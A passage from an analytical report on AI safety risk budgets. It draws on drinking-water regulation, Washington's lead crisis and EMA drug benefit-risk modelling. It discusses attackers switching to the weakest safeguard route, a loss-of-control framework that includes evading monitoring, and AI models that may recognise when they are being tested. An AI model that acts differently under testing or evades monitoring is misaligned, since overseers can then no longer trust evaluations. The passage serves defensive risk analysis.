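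Testing the layers together avoids the need to estimate β but takes many tests. To show with 95 percent confidence that two layers fail together less than 0.01 percent of the time, the developer would need about 30,000 independent attacks with no joint failures. Those attacks should include attempts designed to defeat both layers.

### Attackers who look for the weakest route

Blocking one route may lead an attacker to try another, which undermines any risk budget based on how attacks are distributed today. In a machine, by contrast, strengthening the gearbox doesn't make a worn bearing fail more often.

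Suppose there are ten methods of extracting the same dangerous help from a model. Each works 1 percent of the time and attracts a tenth of the attempts. The developer strengthens the defenses against nine of them until each of those works only 0.1 percent of the time. If attackers still divide their attempts evenly, the overall success rate falls to 0.19 percent. If they all switch to the tenth method, it stays at 1 percent.

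Least-cost allocation works differently against attackers who can find the easiest route. When every route leads to the same harm, making one harder reduces risk only if it is currently the easiest. The developer should therefore aim to bring all the routes down to the same success rate, even if one is expensive to close. Real attackers range from people who know only one method to well-funded groups that can search for the easiest. For the most serious harms, the cautious choice is to budget for the groups that search.

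Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that estimates of cyber risk need constant revision because criminals change their methods. They give the example of the Clop ransomware group, which used to encrypt victims' files as well as steal them and now increasingly only steals them. Their own estimates don't include new defences that AI might make possible, so they could be too high as well as too low.

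### Risk budgets for AI

AI companies have not published budgets of this kind. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, no provider expresses its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability. xAI perhaps comes closest, with a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. That figure specifies severity, but a budget also needs the maximum probability the company will accept.

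Koessler and colleagues argue that measuring risks in common units would help companies spend safety money consistently. A company that sets one capability threshold for hacking and another for persuasion may be accepting far more risk in one area than in the other without knowing it. If it measured both risks in expected deaths or financial losses, it could compare them. Koessler and colleagues add that a company could get this benefit from risk estimates without setting a formal threshold.

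*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn a total risk budget into testable thresholds. It starts with a risk tolerance, such as at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then pairs a key risk indicator, such as a score on hacking tasks, with a key control indicator, such as the share of attacks that the safeguards stop. Any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator determine the third.

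For instance, suppose experts estimate that a model with a certain hacking score would create a 20 percent yearly chance of such damage without safeguards, and the tolerance is 1 percent. If risk falls in proportion to the attacks stopped, the safeguards must stop 95 percent of them. For a stronger model that would create a 50 percent chance, they must stop 98 percent. Campos and colleagues say the developer should pause development if it can't achieve that.

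Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems, so someone would have to divide it between companies as well as between dangers. If five developers each used up a 10 percent yearly tolerance, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 41 percent. No company can solve this alone, and Campos and colleagues, like Koessler and colleagues, think regulators should set the tolerance, as they do in other high-risk industries.

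Other papers divide the risk differently. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes separate budgets for the risks from an AI system's data, hardware and models, with continually updated estimates of how much of each budget the system has used. These budgets show which component needs work but don't by themselves show whether the harm would be a leak or an attack. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) breaks loss of control into misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, which it measures through 13 aspects. If a disaster requires all three, the risks combine more like layers of safeguards and shouldn't be added, and it matters whether the models with bad motives are also the ones that can evade monitoring.

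A threshold chosen to meet a risk budget may still exceed it. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) compares ways of choosing decision thresholds, partly on content-safety datasets. Simple thresholds exceeded the risk budget 42 percent of the time. Learn then Test, the method described earlier that requires statistical evidence, exceeded it 7.8 percent of the time and by much less. But with a 5 percent budget, it could certify only 21.3 percent of the policies, so a strict budget often meant no deployment.

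### Nine estimates of cyber risk

The most detailed attempt to estimate harm from AI misuse is probably the work by Murray and colleagues, who modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. For each kind, they estimated

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The team first estimated each factor without AI. They then estimated how it would change if attackers had a model that could complete certain hacking tasks, and combined the estimates in a simulation that tracked their uncertainty. In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, the estimate fell, which the team attributes partly to AI tools hindering skilled attackers and partly to a flaw in how the estimates handled uncertainty.

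Nine human experts estimated the effects for one case, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other cases, the team had a language model play five different experts. On the ransomware case, the two groups agreed well on probabilities, but the simulated experts gave figures up to 70 percent lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. The increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. One human expert gave a figure for the effect of AI that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert ignored the starting value.

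Disagreements of this size are unsurprising when the answer is a product of four uncertain numbers. If all four were too high or all four too low by a factor of two, the product would be off by a factor of 16. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. A budget based on them might be far too loose or far too strict, and nobody can yet tell which.

### The missing failure data

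The main objection to risk budgets for AI is that nobody has records of how often AI models cause catastrophes, whereas engineers can budget risk because parts fail often enough to count. To show from experience alone that a disaster happens less than once in a million years of operation, a developer would need about three million years of operation without one, and it would have replaced the model by then. Numerical estimates can also make a guess look like a measurement, and a company could use an optimistic estimate to justify a launch.

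In the invented example, the ranking of the packages depends on the average harm per successful misuse, which nobody knows. The table uses an assumed average of €1,000. If one success in 100,000 also contributes to a disaster costing €1 billion, the average rises by €10,000, and the yearly totals become €26.1 million for D and €23.9 million for E. D, which had the lowest total of the five packages, is then worse than E. A test with 1,000 misuse attempts is too small to measure a chance of one in 100,000.

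Defenders of budgets can use the same example. With the other figures unchanged, E is better than D only if the average harm from a successful misuse is above about €3,800, which would require at least one success in about 360,000 to end in such a disaster. A panel can argue about that number and ask experts in biology or security whether it is plausible. Under the three separate limits, the developer would still choose E and rely on some view of how bad misuse is compared with refusals and leaks, but it wouldn't have to state that view.

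Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) also argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that numerical forecasts make mistakes easier to learn from. If AI is forecast to increase damage tenfold and the damage hardly changes, reviewers can find out what went wrong. A forecast that damage will increase "significantly" is much harder to refute. They accept that data on harm from AI is scarce, but point out that the lack of recent biological attacks is still informative because it puts an upper bound on the risk of such attacks.

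This is a good reply to the claim that separate limits avoid guesswork, but it doesn't show that a rough budget should decide a release. Even engineers treat allocation as approximate and use the resulting targets as design guidelines. An AI developer could likewise use a budget to set its limits and check whether they make sense together. The EU's requirement to judge overall risk gives it a reason to do so. The developer would state a range for each estimate and see whether the preferred package changes within that range. Where it does, as with D and E, the developer knows which estimate to investigate first.

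The developer should also leave part of the budget unassigned, because the union bound covers only the listed risks and omits any that nobody has thought of. If the total tolerable risk is 1 percent and the known risks may use only 0.7 percent, 0.3 percent remains for unknown risks, although nobody can say whether that is enough.

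## Conflicting safety limits in drinking water and medicine

Water utilities and drug regulators understand the harms they manage much better than AI developers understand theirs, and for decades they have dealt with measures that reduce one risk and raise another. Both fields use firm limits but still leave part of the decision to judgement.

Chlorine kills most microbes in drinking water, but it also reacts with natural organic matter to form by-products, some of which may cause cancer. In the 1880s typhoid killed about 58 people per 100,000 each year in American cities. By 1938 the rate was 0.67, largely because of better water treatment. Utilities have to weigh the risk of an outbreak from too little disinfection against years of customer exposure to by-products from too much.

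### Two rules written together

In 1993 Cryptosporidium, a parasite that resists chlorine, sickened 400,000 people in Milwaukee and killed at least 50, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Three years later Congress told the agency to balance the risks from microbes against those from disinfection by-products. EPA normally sets each limit as close as feasible to a level with no known health effects. It may now choose a different level if the treatment needed to meet the limit would increase other contaminants or interfere with other treatments. That level must "minimize the overall risk of adverse health effects".

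EPA issued one pair of rules in 1998 and another in January 2006. In the second pair, *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2006) covers by-products, and a companion rule that EPA published a day later under the same title covers microbes. A committee of 21 organisations, including water suppliers, health agencies and environmental groups, had negotiated the main terms of both of these rules.

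The by-products rule limits two groups of chemicals: trihalomethanes to 80 parts per billion (ppb) and haloacetic acids to 60 ppb. Those limits date from 1998, but the 2006 rule changed how utilities average their results. Suppose four sampling sites have yearly trihalomethane averages of 50, 60, 70 and 120 ppb. The utility would pass under the 1998 rule, because the average over all four sites is 75 ppb, but it would fail under the 2006 rule, because every site has to meet the limit.

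The microbial rule requires utilities to test the river or lake they draw from for Cryptosporidium, and to provide more treatment the more parasites they find. It sets no limit at the tap because EPA wanted fewer than one infectious parasite per 10,000 litres, and laboratories can't routinely measure concentrations that low. Most utilities that filter their water already had to remove 99 percent of the parasites. Those with more contaminated sources must add treatment that removes between 90 and 99.7 percent of what is left.

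EPA also considered halving the limit on bromate, a by-product of disinfecting with ozone. It decided against this because many utilities would have cut back on ozone, which kills Cryptosporidium. If EPA had set the bromate limit without considering microbes, it might have made the water more dangerous.

For the other by-products, EPA compared three options, with costs and benefits in millions of dollars a year:

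| Option | Cost | Estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Every site meets the limits as a yearly average (chosen) | 79 | 1,531 |
| No single sample exceeds the limits | 422 | 5,167 |
| Both limits halved, averaged over the whole system | 634 | 7,130 |

The chosen option would prevent an estimated 279 cases of bladder cancer a year, with a range of 103 to 541. On these figures, both stricter options have much larger net benefits, but EPA rejected them because they would have forced a large share of utilities to install expensive new technology. Uncertainty about the benefits makes that decision easier to defend. Nobody had established that chlorinated water causes bladder cancer, so EPA acknowledged that the true benefit could be zero, and a lower valuation of non-fatal cases would halve the estimates.

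EPA estimated that the 1998 microbial rule would prevent between 110,000 and 463,000 illnesses a year. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported that EPA put the rule's cost at $93 million to $133 million a year.

EPA assumed in its forecasts that utilities would keep by-products at least 20 percent below the limits, because that is normal industry practice. Package E in the invented example would miss such a target on all three criteria.

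### Lead in Washington's water

The US Army Corps of Engineers treats Washington, D.C.'s water at the Washington Aqueduct, and a separate utility, then called WASA, delivers it. In the mid-1990s, chlorine levels in the pipes were raised to control bacteria. According to EPA's *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water*, this probably had an unplanned benefit. Chlorine is a strong oxidant, and at those levels it helped turn the deposits inside lead pipes into lead dioxide, which hardly dissolves in water.

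Lead tests in those years found low levels. The federal lead rule assumed that pipes contained a different kind of deposit, which utilities could control by managing the water's pH. Scientists and utilities didn't yet know that Washington's low lead levels depended on the chlorine in its water.

In November 2000 the Aqueduct switched to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia, because it forms fewer by-products. The switch lowered the highest quarterly average for trihalomethanes, a group of these by-products, from 84 ppb in 1999 to 46 ppb in 2006.

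But chloramine is a weaker oxidant than chlorine, so the lead dioxide probably changed into deposits that dissolve more easily, especially at low pH. The pH of Washington's water had varied between about 7.0 and 8.9, and the lower end of that range is poor for controlling such deposits. Lead passed from the pipes into the tap water. In its study, EPA attributed this to the combination of chlorine, pH and chloramine, with the lead pipes themselves as the main source.

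Under US rules, the "action level" for lead was 15 ppb. If more than 10 percent of a utility's samples exceed the action level, the utility has to take steps to reduce exposure (EPA, 2024). WASA exceeded it in the monitoring period from July 2000 to June 2001, and repeatedly after that until the end of 2004.

The routine tests gave a warning within months of the switch, but investigators did not connect the lead to the disinfectant until 2004. One reason may be that WASA had to test only 50 homes a year before 2002, so investigators had little data. A sample that small can also miss a problem. If 15 percent of homes were above the action level, a random sample of 50 would still pass about 22 percent of the time.

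In NRDC's *Lead Coalition Report*, a coalition of campaigners makes the more serious accusation that WASA illegally discarded high results in 2000 and 2001 to avoid reporting that it had exceeded the action level, and that it later failed to inform the public properly.

In spring 2004 the Aqueduct briefly returned to chlorine, and lead levels fell. EPA warned against drawing firm conclusions from so little data. That May a group of experts recommended orthophosphate, a chemical that forms a protective coating inside pipes, according to DC Water's *Treatment Recommended to Address Lead Problem* (2004). The Aqueduct began testing it in part of the city on June 1 and extended it to the whole system on August 23.

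The improvement took some months. DC Water's *WASA Data Shows Declining Lead Levels* reports that lead in the compliance samples still averaged 19.2 ppb over the second half of 2004. None of the first 19 samples in 2005 was above 15 ppb, according to DC Water's *Tests Indicate Lead Levels Continue to Decline* (2005). As of August 2007, WASA had met the action level in every full sampling period since citywide treatment began.

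Def\Con, the procedure described earlier for combining machine-learning defences, is meant to predict this kind of conflict, in which a later measure removes something an earlier protection relies on. But someone would need to enter that dependence into Def\Con, and in Washington nobody knew about it.

### Guidance on changing treatment

EPA's *Microbial and Disinfection Byproduct Rules Simultaneous Compliance Guidance Manual* (1999) gave advice on conflicts between the agency's rules, including a chapter on problems under the lead and copper rule. The manual came out 15 months before Washington's switch, but it was not enough to prevent such problems there.

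The replacement, EPA's *Simultaneous Compliance Guidance Manual* (2007), is more specific about changing disinfectants. It recommends that a utility study corrosion control before introducing chloramine, add a chemical such as orthophosphate to coat the pipes, and manage the chloramine so that bacteria don't convert its ammonia into compounds that lower the pH. EPA's *Simultaneous Compliance Workbook* (2021) adds a simplified set of questions to help any utility that is adding or changing treatment first consider how this would affect its compliance with other legal limits.

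These documents are advice, so their effect depends on the regulations that accompany them. Utilities with good lead results can test less often. Since 2000, those on reduced testing have had to tell their state when they change treatment, and the state can require more tests. At a workshop in May 2004, EPA noted that many utilities had recently changed treatment while on reduced testing. In 2006 it proposed requiring utilities to get state approval before any such change.

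Evidence that the guidance works is limited. Lead levels fell in Washington after the Aqueduct added orthophosphate, but the Aqueduct was responding to an existing lead problem, and WASA was also replacing lead pipes at the time. Later laboratory work supports adding orthophosphate as a precaution, and Washington University in St. Louis' *Keeping lead out of drinking water when switching disinfectants* suggests that it may allow other cities to switch safely. Comparing utilities that followed the guidance with similar ones that didn't would provide better evidence.

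The same article reports that many cities put off switching to chloramine because they feared a lead crisis. That may have been prudent, but it probably left their customers with more by-products than necessary. The lead action level will also fall to 10 ppb in 2028, according to the engineering firm CDM Smith, so a change of disinfectant that is acceptable today may not be acceptable then.

### Approving a drug that has passed its trials

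Some drug trials, such as the migraine trials described earlier, have co-primary endpoints, meaning that the drug must succeed on each of two or more main outcomes chosen in advance. Passing this conjunctive rule is not enough for approval. Regulators then weigh all the drug's benefits against all its harms, including many that had no required threshold.

The FDA does this weighing in words, under headings that cover the disease, existing treatments, benefits, risks and ways to manage the risks. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has experimented with doing it numerically. Angelis and Phillips, in *Advancing structured decision-making in drug regulation at the FDA and EMA*, describe an early 2011 test of the numerical approach on belimumab, the first new drug for lupus in 56 years. EMA's assessors agreed that the drug's benefits were modest but disagreed about its safety.

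Five experts met for a day in a session run by one of the article's two authors. They compared a 10 mg dose, a 1 mg dose and a placebo on nine criteria, which they weighted by the swing method described earlier. The first six criteria in the table are benefits and the last three are harms.

| Criterion | Weight | 10 mg | 1 mg | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate fall in disease activity (% of patients) | 2.3 | 16 | 15 | 18 |
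| Large fall in disease activity (%) | 5.9 | 37 | 33 | 23 |
| Doctor's overall rating no worse (%) | 1.2 | 75 | 76 | 66 |
| No new flares on a standard index (%) | 3.5 | 75.2 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| Steroid dose substantially reduced (%) | 3.9 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 12.3 |
| Severe flares per patient per year | 39.1 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.51 |
| Potential serious side effects (judged, 100 is safest) | 16.0 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
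| Serious infections (%) | 23.4 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Hypersensitivity reactions (%) | 4.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| **Total score (higher is better)** | 100 | 38 | 42 | 40 |

The 1 mg dose scored highest, but by only two points. A slightly higher weight on hypersensitivity would have put the placebo first, and cutting the weight on potential side effects from 16 to about 12 would have put the 10 mg dose ahead of the 1 mg dose.

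The data may have mattered as much as the weights. EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012) gives the rate of hypersensitivity reactions at the lower dose as 0.3 percent, not 1.3 percent. On the report's 0 to 2 percent scale, the difference is worth about 2.4 points, more than the 1 mg dose's lead.

The criterion for potential side effects covered dangers, such as tumours, that the experts thought possible but that had not occurred in the trials. When they set this criterion's weight to zero, the 10 mg dose scored 46 and the other two options scored 33 each. Angelis and Phillips say this helped resolve the disagreement. Three months later, EMA's committee gave the drug a positive opinion without having seen the model.

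The exercise showed the assessors exactly what they disagreed about. But AI developers shouldn't copy the practice of removing a danger from the score because no trial had detected it. Trials and misuse tests often miss rare harms. EMA did at least stress the need for long-term follow-up in its public assessment.

EMA tested similar models on five drugs, taking less than a working day for each, and kept the results out of its official assessments. Participants rated the modelling above their usual process on all 20 survey questions. Even so, the 2012 report recommends a full model mainly for "difficult or contentious cases". EMA now accepts such models from companies but doesn't require them. For general use, it adopted a table of the main effects and their uncertainties, with no weights or total.

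Part of the reason seems to be that choosing weights reveals value judgements. Angelis and Phillips observe that disclosing these judgements is "a very sensitive issue", and EMA does not report how its committee combines the evidence. The belimumab trial suggests a more practical reason. A binding score would have selected the 1 mg dose, but a small change in one weight would have made it select the placebo, and the experts were unsure of the weights they had chosen.

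Doing nothing can also score better than acting. In another model that Angelis and Phillips describe, two drugs for overactive bladder scored worse than a placebo, because the placebo's safety made up for its small benefit. A placebo is roughly the counterpart of an AI model that refuses every request. The placebo's higher score could be right if the drugs did more harm than good, but a regulator would want to examine the weights closely before accepting it.

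### Lessons for AI developers

The bromate decision is the best precedent for setting AI limits jointly. Before tightening a limit on wrongful refusals, for example, a developer or regulator should ask which mitigations companies would weaken to meet it, and what harms those mitigations prevent. EPA could make this kind of comparison because it wrote both rules and the law required it to consider them together. For AI, separate teams or regulators may each be responsible for one limit, in which case nobody would be responsible for rejecting a stricter limit because of its effect on the others.

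The change in averaging also applies to deployment thresholds. A misuse rate could average 1.9 percent over all languages but reach 6 percent in one of them, and attackers would use that language. A developer can apply the limit to each language or type of user separately, although this will take many more test requests.

The EPA's approach to Cryptosporidium resembles a capability threshold, since it requires more treatment for more contaminated source water. It is a sensible model for harms too rare to measure directly. A developer can't count the biological attacks its safeguards prevent, but it can require stronger safeguards for a model with more dangerous knowledge.

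Washington's experience supports full testing after every change, including tests of risks the change was not meant to affect. A long record of good results is a poor reason to skip these tests, because a model may be passing for a reason nobody has identified, as Washington's water did. Someone also has to be able to act on the results. AI developers can often restore the previous mitigation package within hours and see whether the problem goes away, while the Aqueduct took more than three years to try chlorine again.

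Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Lead and orthophosphate react in the same way every year, so a utility can rely on what others have learned, but a new model may respond differently to the same safety training. Utilities and doctors also know how much lead is in a litre of water or how much belimumab is in an infusion, and can study what that amount does to people. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much harm a given amount of dangerous advice causes.

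Drug regulators can rely on randomized controlled trials. An AI developer could likewise randomly assign ordinary users to two packages of safety mitigations and compare the rates of wrongful refusals. It can't compare catastrophic misuse this way, because the events are too rare and waiting for them would be indefensible.

The largest difference is that people attacking an AI system adapt to its defences and look for the weakest one. Some AI models may also recognise when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's software did. Parasites and lead pipes present neither problem. A water treatment that removes 99 percent of parasites this year will probably do so next year if the utility maintains it, but an AI filter that stops 99 percent of known attacks may stop far fewer once people have had a month to look for ways around it. An AI developer therefore has to keep testing even when it has changed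 nothing.
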